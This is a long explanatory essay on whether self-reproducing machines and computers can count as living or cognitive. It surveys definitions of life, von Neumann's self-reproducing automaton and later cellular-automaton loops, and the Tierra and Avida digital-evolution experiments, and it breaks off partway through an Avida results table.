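# Whether Self-Reproducing Machines or Computers Can Count as Living or Cognitive Systems

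## What it means to call a machine living or cognitive

A self-reproducing machine is a device or program that builds another system of its own kind, which can also reproduce. Philosophers considered the idea from the seventeenth century on, and in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann made it a problem for science and engineering. Computers raise a similar question because they now do many things that once required a human mind. Biologists, computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about whether either kind of machine counts as living or cognitive, and much of the disagreement is about what "living" and "cognitive" mean.

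In the best-known story on the subject, René Descartes tells Queen Christina of Sweden that animals are a kind of mechanical automaton. In Moshe Sipper and James Reggia's version, published in Scientific American (2001), the queen points to a clock and tells him to make sure it has offspring. The story is probably untrue. *Animals and Machines*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, describes a long search for an original source, including letters to historians who specialise in Descartes and Christina. None of them knew of one. The earliest version found is in a 1924 text by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, in which the queen says only that she never saw her watch give birth to baby watches.

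The objection is old. In 1683 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle observed that a male and a female "dog-machine" will in time produce a third little machine, while two watches can lie side by side for as long as they last without producing another. Thomas Hobbes had leaned the other way in 1651, asking why a watch should not be granted an artificial life if the heart is a spring and the nerves are strings. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley described a watch containing tools for making more watches. He did not treat the idea as absurd, and denied only that such a watch would remove the need for a designer.

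Fontenelle's comparison implies both that whatever cannot reproduce is not alive and that whatever does reproduce is alive. Neither claim follows from the other. Christina's remark, if she made it, relies only on the first, but the view that a self-copying robot would be alive relies on the second.

It also helps to separate three questions that people often ask together: whether a machine is alive; whether it is cognitive, in the broad sense of taking in information and using it to guide behaviour flexibly; and whether it is conscious, so that it feels like something to be that machine. Descartes separated life from mind when he called animals machines and reserved conscious thought for humans. Modern researchers do not always separate the questions. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked 68 researchers to define life. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, a computer scientist,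 ended her answer with the equation "Life = cognition", and Martin Picard, who studies behavioural medicine, included consciousness in his definition. Larissa Albantakis distinguished life from consciousness. She wrote that consciousness is the feeling of being, while life is a functional notion that one can break down into processes such as reproduction and maintaining a stable internal state. Jeremy Gunawardena added that inanimate things learn too, so learning alone does not make something alive.

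The first two questions are the subject here. Consciousness comes in only where an argument about life or cognition leans on it.

### Five families of definition

Thermodynamic definitions of life start from how organisms maintain order. Physical systems left alone drift towards disorder, which physicists measure as entropy, but organisms seem to resist this drift for decades. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, gave the standard answer in *What Is Life?* (1944): an organism keeps its own order by generating entropy in its surroundings. Fire is hard to exclude if a definition requires only a flow of energy, because a flame takes in fuel and oxygen, holds a recognisable shape while its material streams through it, gives off heat, spreads, and goes out when it lacks fuel or oxygen. One way to exclude it is to require, as Francis Heylighen, another of the 68, does, that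 a living system act to compensate for changes that threaten its upkeep, which a flame does not do.

The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti proposed a more specific model, a minimal living system he called the chemoton. It has three coupled parts. A metabolic cycle turns nutrients into building blocks, a membrane encloses the cycle and grows from its products, and a template molecule carries information. Copying the template releases a by-product that the membrane needs to grow, so the contents and the membrane double together and the whole system can divide. Most people would call a mature human red blood cell a living cell, yet it does not fully fit this model. It has a membrane and breaks down sugar, but it lost its nucleus, and the DNA in it, before it entered the bloodstream.

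The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela define living systems by autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes makes the components and the boundary that keep the network going. They treat reproduction as secondary, since a thing has to exist before it can multiply. Viruses are a hard case because they make nothing outside a cell and so fail this criterion, yet they have genes and adapt to their hosts, and biologists trace their ancestry with the methods they use for organisms.

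The fourth family of definitions centers on evolution. NASA's working definition, which Bender and colleagues trace to a suggestion by the astronomer Carl Sagan, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". If someone grinds up a crystal of sodium chlorate and drops the powder into a fresh solution, new crystals grow from the fragments, which looks a little like reproduction. But the crystal does not meet the definition, because Darwinian evolution needs heritable variation, and chance defects in one crystal do not pass to its "offspring" in a form that selection could accumulate.

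Requiring living things to reproduce seems to exclude the mule, which eats, heals and learns but, with very rare exceptions, leaves no descendants. Two contributors to *What Lives?* address this problem. Jamie Davies applies the requirement to populations, which can reproduce even if some of their members can't. Eörs Szathmáry distinguishes living systems from units of evolution and allows that each can occur without the other. Both views allow a mule to be alive, but they also mean that we can't settle whether a single machine is alive by watching whether it copies itself.

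The remaining family of definitions draws no sharp line between living and nonliving things. Under cluster definitions, a thing is alive if it has enough of a set of properties that tend to occur together. Under graded definitions, a thing can be more or less alive. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, expects life to turn out like happiness, with many dimensions that vary somewhat independently. He suspects that, averaged over these dimensions, earthworms are very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes a little, and rocks negligibly.

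Averaging the scores is difficult because the list of properties doesn't determine how much weight each one should get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus scores 0.9 for heredity and 0 for metabolism, while a flame scores 0 and 0.6. With equal weights, the virus averages 0.45 and the flame 0.30. If metabolism counts double, the virus averages 0.30 and the flame 0.40. A machine that scores high on one property and zero on another will also move up or down the scale depending on the weights.

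| | Flame | Crystal | Mule | Virus outside a cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chemoton | No | No | Yes | No |
| Autopoietic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Darwinian | No | No | Only as part of a population | Disputed: it evolves, but only with a host |
| Graded | Slightly | Negligibly | Strongly | Weakly |

The chemoton and autopoietic rows match in all four cases. They would differ for a simple cell-like droplet that made its own parts and membrane but had no template, which would count as autopoietic but not as a chemoton.

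### Modelling life and being alive

Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, robots and test tubes, distinguish a weak claim about programs from a strong one. The weak claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that a program can model life. Such a program is a simulation, which represents a process, as an epidemiologist's model represents an outbreak without infecting anyone. The strong claim is that the right program is alive when it runs, which would make it a realization, an actual instance of the process.

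Sceptics of the strong claim point out that a simulated storm leaves the computer dry. Its defenders reply that a program simulating an adding machine really does add. The two sides disagree about whether life is more like rain or more like addition. Functionalists say it is like addition, because they hold that being alive depends on organization, not material. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who co-wrote *What Lives?*, takes this side outright. He defines life as a self-modifying computational phase of matter, where the "matter" may be anything that supports computation, including a computer. František Baluška, a cell biologist, defines life as "Living Cells and All Their Constructs", which excludes programs unless they count as constructs.

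Timothy Jackson treats tools and machines as parts of the extended bodies of the organisms that build them, so a computer belongs to the lineage of life but is not itself an organism. Sonia Sultan confines life to naturally occurring systems. Her definition excludes engineered machines whatever they do, so the exclusion follows from how she defines the word rather than from evidence about machines.

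A program can realize one process and merely simulate another. When a program copies its own code into a free stretch of memory, the copying really happens, because memory now holds two sequences of instructions instead of one. When the same program "eats", its food may be only a number that decreases. The program could then really reproduce while only simulating metabolism. If a robot assembles a second robot from parts, the second robot is clearly not a simulation, but how much else the first would have to do to count as living remains an open question.

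### What 68 researchers answered

*What Lives?* is the most systematic recent attempt to see how these views relate. It appeared as a preprint in 2025, then in the journal *Biological Theory*; the figures below come from the preprint. Bender and colleagues emailed people whose peer-reviewed papers bore on the question of life. They asked for definitions of about three sentences and let respondents consider life beyond Earth. Of the 68 respondents, 41 work in the United States and nine in Britain. Two of the definitions came from co-authors, Agüera y Arcas and the biologist Michael Levin. The authors state that the sample does not statistically represent any field.

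They first sorted the answers by hand. Just over half, 54%, treated life as a matter of degree. The sort undercounts answers that mention reproduction, the property Fontenelle thought decisive. The category for replication, reproduction, evolution and heredity has only fourteen names, and it omits George Ellis, whose definition begins with an open system that reproduces, and Audrey Dussutour, who put reproduction first on her list.

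Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B then scored every pair of definitions from −1, for incompatible frameworks, to 1, for full alignment. Each model scored each pair three times in each order, and the authors averaged the resulting 18 scores per pair into a single value *r*. They converted it to a distance, *d* = √(2(1 − *r*)), which is 0 for full agreement and 2 for full opposition. A clustering algorithm started with each of the 68 definitions in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their two most dissimilar members. The authors stopped the merging where going further would have combined clearly different ideas. This left eight groups, and Claude wrote a title and a consensus definition for each.

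| Group | Members | Core idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | A goal-directed system that uses information to keep itself going |
| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | Order far from equilibrium, inside a semi-permeable boundary |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | A physical and chemical system that sustains and reproduces itself |
| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | A pattern that keeps recreating the conditions for its own existence |
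| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | Definitions as tools for particular research problems |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Information that copies itself in a physical medium |
| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | "Alive" as a category that observers impose |
| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | Movement, proliferation and dependence on other living things |

The two largest groups contain 66% of the definitions, and Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus there. A hand-picked sample can't support that conclusion. Levin's own definition calls living things cognitive systems, and he and his co-authors invited several people who think along similar lines, which may partly explain the size of the first group.

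The groups in the supplementary files differ from the eight groups in number and membership, because the first three files each show the clustering from one model's scores, while the eight groups come from the average of all three. Claude's scores alone gave seven groups, and Llama's and GPT-4o's gave eleven each. The physicist Paul Davies, for example, is in "Cognitive Agency" in Bender and colleagues' file for Claude, in a group of 32 called "Self-Organizing Systems" in the Llama file, and in "Informational Emergence" in the GPT-4o file. Llama's scores also put Baluška, who writes about living cells, in the same group as Agüera y Arcas, who writes about life on a computer, although their views on machines are about as far apart as any in the sample.

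Across all three models, only 53.7% of pairs were consistently placed together or consistently apart. The broad map may still be accurate, but any one researcher's place in it is uncertain. The study's conclusion that definitions of life form a continuous landscape also calls for caution, because the models scored similarity on a continuous scale to begin with. Even if opinions do vary smoothly, that would not show that life itself comes in degrees.

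Bender and colleagues suggest that current language models might sit between "Cognitive Autonomy" and "Informational Self-Replication", since these systems process information and behave in goal-directed ways but lack material autonomy and self-maintenance. This is a conjecture, because the points on the map are definitions and the study placed no machine, virus or animal among them.

The contributors did not reach agreement. A 2026 special issue of the journal *Organisms*, *What is Life?*, publishes the email exchange among several of them. Kofman, Adami and colleagues introduce it in *Defining Life*, where they remark that experts still disagree about whether a definition of life is possible or even useful.

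### Whether a definition could settle the matter

The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba have argued since 2002 that searching for a definition of life is a mistake. A definition can settle every case for a word like "bachelor", because convention made the category of unmarried men. But a sixteenth-century investigator of water could list its properties (wet, clear, good at dissolving things) and still have no way to tell which of them mattered. Chemists of the period called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or strong water. Molecular theory resolved the confusion, which a better list of properties could not have done. In a passage that the University of Colorado Boulder quotes, Cleland and Chyba say we are in the same position with life because we lack a general theory of living systems. All the life anyone has studied also seems to descend from a common ancestor,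 so it is hard to say which of its shared features are essential and which are inherited accidents.

The word "life" can be useful even without a definition. Cleland (2022) defends it in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’*, replying to another writer's proposal that astrobiologists drop the word if they cannot define it. She argues that scientists use "water" productively without a definition. Even "H₂O" does not define water, in her view, because a single molecule lacks some of water's properties, such as temperature.

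Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, reached a similar verdict in 2012 on other grounds. In his view, defining life is either impossible or pointless, depending on which concept the definition is meant to capture. Defining the everyday concept is impossible because everyday judgements about what is alive do not follow a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. A scientific definition is pointless because there are several scientific concepts of life. Evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and artificial-life researchers need the word for different purposes, and their definitions need not agree.

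If Cleland is right, there may well be a fact about whether a given machine is alive, but we are badly placed to know it until someone has a theory of life. If Machery is right, the question has no single answer, and the useful reply is to ask which discipline it comes from. Albantakis goes furthest, calling being alive "just a label" and saying that a definition can be more or less useful but never right or wrong. The water analogy assumes that life is a natural kind, a category that exists whatever we call it, but McShea thinks there is a good case that it isn't.

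Researchers can test many properties of a machine without accepting any of the five families of definition. They can check whether it constructs another machine of its kind and whether the copy can do the same. They can list what the host environment supplies, meaning whatever the machine relies on but does not make, such as finished parts, an interpreter for its code, or human assistance. They can check whether copying errors pass to later generations and affect how well those generations copy. They can damage the machine to see whether it rebuilds itself from raw material and energy or needs an engineer to repair it, and they can cut its power and observe what happens then and when the power returns. For cognition, they can change the machine's circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes to suit them. Anyone who does accept one of the definitions will have to run these tests.

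## Von Neumann's proof that a machine can build a copy of itself

Manufacture usually yields something simpler than whatever made it. A car plant, for example, is more complicated than a car, and no car plant builds car plants. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, describes von Neumann's interest in the contrast with organisms, which reproduce and whose descendants can grow more complex. A machine apparently has to be more complex than any machine it builds, because it must contain a full description of the product and the equipment for following that description. If this argument were sound, the queen's objection to Descartes would apply to every possible machine, not only to clocks.

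In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann remarked that thinking about organisms and thinking about machine tools lead to opposite conclusions about whether a machine can make something as complex as itself, and that each conclusion can seem obvious. He suspected that both hold, over different ranges of complexity. Machines below some minimum can only make simpler machines, and those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so. By complexity he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, and he admitted that he had no way to measure it. He guessed that the threshold, counted simply in parts, is in the millions.

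### Reading the description and copying it

Von Neumann set out a solution in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948. He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among a large supply of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds. The machine has to pick up parts and join them, but it does not have to make them. The choice of parts matters because counting a whole organism as one part would make the problem trivial, while counting only atoms as parts would turn it into a problem in chemistry. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the self-reproducing machines of the mid-twentieth century, quotes his advice to choose the parts by common sense.

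A description of any machine X, written Φ(X), lists the steps for building X and is coded on a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. The self-reproducing machine has three components. The constructor, A, takes in Φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts. It can build machines larger than itself because the description supplies the extra complexity. The copier, B, duplicates Φ(X) link by link, whatever machine it describes. The controller, C, switches on A and B in the right order, attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and releases it.

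None of the three can reproduce itself. But X can be any machine, so it can be A + B + C. Call this combination M and give it its own description, Φ(M). In the 1949 version of the scheme, A uses up a chain as it reads, so the outcome depends on how many copies B leaves for it:

| Step | If B leaves two copies | If B leaves three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M + Φ(M) | M + Φ(M) |
| B copies the description | M + 2Φ(M) | M + 3Φ(M) |
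| A builds a second M and uses up one copy | 2M + Φ(M) | 2M + 2Φ(M) |
| C attaches a description and separates the machines | M, and M + Φ(M) | Two of M + Φ(M) |

Von Neumann specified two copies of the description, which is enough for a complete offspring but leaves the parent without a description, so it can't reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, pointed out that a third copy solves this. The problem does not arise in the 1948 version, where A builds the offspring from the description without destroying it and B then copies the description.

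One worry is that a complete description of the machine would have to include the description it carries, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Suppose each part takes *k* links of chain to describe, where *k* is at least 1, and the machine without its chain has *N* parts. A chain of *L* links that described both the machine and itself would need *k*(*N* + *L*) links, which is always more than *L*, so no finite chain can describe both.

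Von Neumann's chain describes only M, so *L* = *kN*, which is finite. B makes the offspring's chain by copying the old one without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the regress stops because the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy.

The same method works in English. The text consists of the instruction *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks*, followed by the same phrase in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instruction will write out the whole text again. Writing the phrase without quotation marks does what A does, producing a new working instruction, and writing it in quotation marks does what B does, producing the material for the next round.

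The scheme may still look circular, because M helps to build M. Von Neumann replied that there is no vicious circle, since the steps have a definite order. An engineer can design A, B and C to handle any X, without having M in mind. The engineer writes Φ(M) and inserts it only after that design is complete.

### Inheritance, and the comparison with DNA

Let D be any other machine, such as one that makes a useful tool. If M carries the description Φ(M + D), it will build M + D and attach a copy of Φ(M + D). The offspring has a component that its parent lacked, but this is not yet a real gain in complexity, because the parent already carried a description of D. A real gain requires a change in the description itself.

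Suppose an accident alters one element at random. If the change is in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce. If it is in the part of the chain that describes A, B or C, the parent still works but its offspring will usually be sterile. If it is in the part that describes D, the offspring will have a modified component, D′, and a description of D′, and will pass both on. Von Neumann called this the typical non-lethal mutant. Damage to the body of D impairs the parent's tool-making but not its offspring's, because A builds them from the unaltered chain.

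D′ might be more elaborate than D, so it is logically possible for a line of machines to grow more complex over the generations, but this doesn't show that they would. Random changes can add up to better machines only if enough of the changes are harmless, and machines built to von Neumann's plan are so fragile that most changes wreck them. Only experiments can show how far such evolution goes, and the best evidence comes from programs that evolve.

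*Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (Sipper, 1998) describes work from the early 1970s in which John Case studied machines that build distorted versions of themselves. Some lines of descent end in a sterile machine, and others return to an earlier design every few generations. Case showed that, for many such properties, no general procedure can determine from the first machine whether its descendants will have them. One working copy therefore doesn't establish whether a machine's line will continue.

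James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, more than four years after the Pasadena lecture, and biologists then found that cells use genetic information in the same two ways. To build proteins, a cell transcribes a gene into RNA, and ribosomes read the RNA and assemble the protein, roughly as A does. Before the cell divides, other enzymes copy the DNA without carrying out its instructions, as B would. Sipper draws the same parallel but calls the copying "transcription", which biologists use only for making RNA; DNA replication is the closer match. Oswald Avery and his colleagues had published strong evidence in 1944 that DNA is the genetic material, although Sipper writes that nobody had discovered this when von Neumann began. The structure of DNA, and the way cells copy and read it, were still unknown then.

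The separation between a description and the thing that carries it out was not obvious at the time. In 1944 Schrödinger had described chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's correction that the genetic code "contains only a description of the executive function, not the function itself".

Von Neumann acknowledged that the comparison with genes is imperfect, because his chain describes the whole machine while a gene probably contains only general cues. M is a good model of how heredity can work, but a poor model of how a cell comes into being. M assembles its copy beside it from loose parts, whereas a cell grows and divides, so each daughter receives membrane and working ribosomes from the parent as well as DNA.

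### From floating parts to a grid of cells

In June 1948 von Neumann described the parts in more detail to a small group of friends in Princeton. Of the eight kinds, four handled signals, one was a rigid girder, one welded parts together, one cut them apart, and one was a "muscle" that contracted when stimulated. The machine would test each part that drifted against it to identify its kind. For instance, a muscle would contract, and a girder would not transmit a signal.

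A full design of this sort would have required a lot of geometry that had little to do with the logic of reproduction. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a cellular automaton instead, which is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and its neighbours' states. A "machine" on such a grid is a pattern of states, and only signals have to move.

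Von Neumann chose an infinite square grid in which each cell has 29 possible states and responds to the four cells that touch its sides. One state is blank. Twenty are working states, in which cells carry, combine and delay signals, much as wires and switches do. The other eight are intermediate states. A blank cell passes through some of them over four or five steps as incoming signals turn it into a working cell. Signals can also turn a working cell blank again. To build something, the machine extends a constructing arm into a blank region and sets the cells there one after another.

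The grid also gives the machine more help than the reservoir did, because the host environment now includes the rule. Under that rule, every blank cell can become any component the machine needs once the right signals arrive.

Von Neumann had not finished the design when he died in 1957, and Burks completed it. In the late 1960s the computer scientist Edgar Codd cut the number of cell states from 29 to 8. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours, so von Neumann's rule has to cover 29⁵, or about 20.5 million, combinations of states, while Codd's covers only 8⁵, or 32,768. The simpler rule required a far larger machine, of about 100 million cells by Sipper's account, although a few years later Devore simplified the system and reduced the number to about 100,000.

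Codd and von Neumann both wanted a universal constructor, a machine that builds any machine of a given class from its description. In 1984 Christopher Langton asked how small a pattern could be if it only had to copy itself. His answer was a loop of 86 cells, based on a component of Codd's machine. The loop is a closed channel with a protective sheath and a short outer arm. Signals circulate in the channel, and each splits in two at the junction with the arm. One copy continues around the loop, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it acts as an instruction. The arm grows, turns corners and closes into a second loop containing the same signals. Like von Neumann's machine, the loop uses its description in two ways, copying the signals at the junction and carrying them out at the tip.

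| Machine | States per cell | Approximate number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's universal constructor | 29 | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Codd's universal constructor | 8 | 100,000,000 |
| Langton's loop | 8 | 86 |
| Byl's loop | 6 | 12 |
| Smallest loop of Reggia and his colleagues | 6 | 5 |

These sizes come from Sipper, who notes that published estimates for von Neumann's machine disagree, perhaps partly because they count different things. The figure of 200,000 in *From Idea to Reality* includes both the machine and its tape. The small loops are also relevant to von Neumann's guess about a threshold in the millions. Cells in a grid aren't comparable with floating parts, but a five-cell pattern that makes another five-cell pattern shows that something can produce its equal in complexity without being large. If there is a threshold, it must be for richer abilities than copying.

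### Checking the figures for the first computer version

In 1995 Umberto Pesavento published the first nearly complete implementation of von Neumann's design. Writers usually describe it as having 6,329 cells and taking about 63 billion steps to make one copy, but both figures can be misleading.

The 6,329 cells make up the machine's body. Its tape has another 145,315, so the complete replicator has 151,644 cells, about 24 times as many as the body alone. Each body cell takes roughly 23 tape cells to describe, so *k* in the earlier calculation is about 23. Pesavento also allowed 32 states per cell instead of 29, and Sipper notes that the three extra states made the constructor substantially smaller.

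The reported figure of 63 billion steps is believable. A signal on the grid can advance only one cell per step. If the machine has to send signals over distances comparable to the length of the tape for each tape cell it handles, the total number of steps should grow with the square of that length. The tape is 145,315 cells long, and the square of that is about 21 billion, a third of the reported figure. Two later replicators of the same kind, with tapes of 56,325 and 44,155 cells, need about 9.6 billion and 5.9 billion steps, which are also about three times the squares of their tape lengths.

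Sipper wrote in 1998 that Pesavento had not demonstrated self-replication in 1995, because the tape was too large to simulate. At 1,000 steps a second, a single copy would have taken two years. Full runs became practical in 2008, when programmers extended the program Golly to handle these grids. Golly stores the future of each region it computes and reuses the result wherever an identical region appears, so a desktop computer can finish a copy in minutes. In the same year, William Buckley published a replicator that works under von Neumann's original 29-state rule. It has 18,589 cells plus a tape of 294,844.

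Building the grid in hardware is harder. Beuchat and Haenni, whose work Sipper describes, made electronic boxes that each behave as one of von Neumann's cells. They joined 25 boxes to make a pulser, a component that sends out a fixed sequence of signals when it receives a single signal. A complete replicator would need many thousands of boxes, and its "offspring" would be a pattern of states in boxes that people had already built.

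### Copying that hardly counts

A crystal also makes more of itself, so one could object that self-reproduction is too common to be very informative. Sipper describes an even starker case, a cellular automaton in which every cell is either 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. One step therefore adds the pattern to four copies of itself, each shifted by one cell in a different direction, with 1 + 1 counting as 0.

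Applying the rule a second time shifts all five copies again. Every combination of two different shifts then occurs twice and cancels out, which leaves the original and four copies, each two cells away from it. After four steps the distance is four cells, after eight steps it is eight, and so on. Any pattern that fits into a four-by-four square of cells therefore appears five times after four steps. A random scatter of dots is copied just as an intricate design is, because the rule alone produces the copies.

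In 1949, von Neumann responded to the crystal example by requiring that a self-reproducing system also be able to undergo heritable mutations. This excludes the crystal, which lacks heritable variation, but not the dots, because a change to one dot appears in all five copies and in the copies of those copies. The definition therefore also needs a condition on where the copying comes from.

One proposal is to count only universal constructors. This excludes both the crystal and the dots, but it is much too strict for living things, since no bacterium can build every machine that might be described to it. Langton remarked that natural systems probably can't do universal construction. Copying doesn't require it either. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a commentator who calls universality "absurdly overkill" for this purpose, and Langton's loop copies itself without it. Smith had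 already shown that a machine able to perform any computation can reproduce without being a universal constructor. According to Sipper, Smith's existence proof took two pages, while von Neumann's construction took a book.

Universality is useful for evolution, though. If A can build anything in a given class, changing the description can produce a new kind of offspring without changing A. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, saw the same arrangement in biology, where evolution can extend the genetic instructions and leave the basic biochemical machinery as it is. By contrast, the signals in Langton's loop describe a loop and little else, so altering them is far more likely to ruin the copy than to improve it.

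Langton's weaker requirement is that a replicator contain a description that it both interprets and copies. The crystal and the dots fail, while a bacterium, von Neumann's machine and the 86-cell loop all pass. This seems the best of the three tests for whether a thing takes part in its own copying, but it has two weaknesses. First, as stated, it excludes the loops designed by Ibáñez and his colleagues, which direct their own copying but have no fixed description. They inspect themselves and produce the description as they build. Second, the test doesn't measure how much of the copying is due to the pattern and how much to the rule it runs under. Langton's rule was written for loops of this kind, and as loops shrink to a dozen cells or fewer, the rule accounts for more and more of the copying.

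### Rosen's paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen raised a more basic objection, that the idea of a self-reproducing machine contains a contradiction. He treated a machine as a function *f* that turns each input from a set *X* into an output in a set *Y*. The machine reproduces itself if *f* is one of its own outputs. But we can't define a function without first specifying its possible outputs, so we would need *Y* to define *f*, even though *Y* already includes *f*.

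Rosen was right that in standard set theory, where a function is a set of input-output pairs, no function can have itself as one of its own values. The mistake is to identify the machine with the function. A constructor builds an arrangement of parts, and that arrangement carries out a function when it runs. We can define the set of all finite arrangements of von Neumann's parts, or of all finite patterns on his grid, without mentioning constructors. M is a member of that set. It turns descriptions into members of the set, and one of those members can be another M without contradiction.

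Programmers rely on the same distinction when they apply a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, to its own source code. The output is a file containing a working compiler, not the mathematical function that the compiler computes, so the paradox does not arise.

This answer shows only that self-reproduction is possible in principle. Calling a constructor "universal" does not guarantee that it can build itself, so someone still has to check this for each particular constructor. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that von Neumann avoided this difficulty by considering only machines that begin at rest. The arm can then finish the whole pattern before a signal starts it, whereas a half-built machine that was already running could disturb its own construction. Rosen's later theory of organisms makes a different case against machines, one that does not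 depend on the 1959 paradox.

### Energy, materials and repair

Von Neumann's construction removes one reason for denying that machines can be alive, the belief that no machine could have offspring as complex as itself. It is much weaker evidence that a self-reproducing machine would be alive. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the construction doesn't deal with fuel or energy and has no system of self-maintenance, so outside damage could easily disable the machine. In the floating-parts model, von Neumann planned to return to energy later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. The grid model has no need for an energy source, because the rule keeps updating every cell forever without one.

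Von Neumann's model also leaves out how materials are made. The parts in the reservoir are already finished, and a muscle works from the moment the machine picks it up. A bacterium growing on sugar and salts, by contrast, has to make nearly all of its own components. M therefore reproduces without a metabolism, unlike the mule, which has a metabolism but is sterile.

In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann pointed out that organisms and machines deal with damage differently. A damaged membrane will reconstruct itself, but a vacuum tube with a short circuit will not. Engineers designed the computers of the time to stop at the first error so that somebody could find the fault. An organism keeps going, ignores errors that don't matter, and works around the ones that do. He thought a living body would not run for a millisecond if it had to stop and correct every mistake. Nothing in A, B or C lets the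 machine handle damage this way, although D could in principle be a repair system if someone knew how to design one.

Von Neumann also acknowledged that he had taken the parts for granted. He told his audience in Illinois that doing so had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. That half included how real molecules come to form parts that behave in the required way, and why the parts that organisms use have the sizes and structures they do.

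## Experiments with programs that copy themselves and evolve

Random changes break ordinary software as easily as they would break von Neumann's machines. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) noted that very few of the possible programs for a real computer work, so a random change nearly always produces a broken one. He therefore invented a computer whose programs were more likely to keep working after a random change.

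### Tierra

The computer, Tierra, exists only as software, and its machine language has just 32 instructions. A Tierra program finds a place in memory by searching for a matching pattern of instructions instead of using a numerical address, much as one protein finds another by the shape of its surface. Running the programs on a virtual machine was also a safety measure, because outside Tierra they are only data and can't spread between computers as viruses do.

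Ray wrote one self-copying program by hand and called it the ancestor. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which only mark places in the program. The ancestor finds its own first and last instructions, subtracts their addresses to get its length, obtains a free block of memory that long and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. Tierra then gives the copy its own virtual processor. The shared memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. When it is about 80% full, the operating system starts deleting programs, beginning with the oldest and those that have made the most errors. The operating system also flips bits at random, most often during copying, when it flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

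Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In Ray's example, a single flipped bit turns a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The program then measures its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring has no copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against overwriting, so the short program can run a neighbour's copying routine, and it has much less to copy. When full-length programs became scarce, the parasites could no longer find a copying routine and died off. The hosts then recovered, in the same cycles seen in predators and prey.

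Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that borrowed their copying routine and used it to make more hyper-parasites. Ray had not designed any of these programs. Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, reported that the smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

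Ray said he wanted to "synthesize rather than simulate life". He would call a system living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, by which he meant evolving structures its creator did not design or foresee. Computer viruses fail the second condition, but he believed Tierra met both.

The evidence that Tierra's programs reproduce is as good as it could be. Open-ended evolution is harder to establish, because no finite run can show that new features will keep appearing. In Ray's longest runs, which executed up to 2.86 billion instructions, the typical program stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and grew no further. Two communities died out after their programs had grown so long that probably hardly any copies were free of errors. The 22-instruction program is impressively optimized, but it does less than its 80-instruction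 ancestor could, and von Neumann asked whether such lineages could gain abilities.

### Avida

Avida, a related system from 1993, lets researchers reward programs for doing something besides copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test whether mutation and selection could produce an ability that depends on many instructions working together.

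Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Copying a program introduced 0.225 mutations on average. A program could also read in 32-bit strings, combine them, and output the result. It received extra processor time if the output was correct for one of nine logic functions. The hardest function, called EQU, compares two strings and outputs 1 at each position where they match and 0 elsewhere.

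The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Performing a function that requires at least *n* NAND operations multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ. EQU requires five, so performing it multiplied the time by 32. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it couldn't replicate.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
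|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

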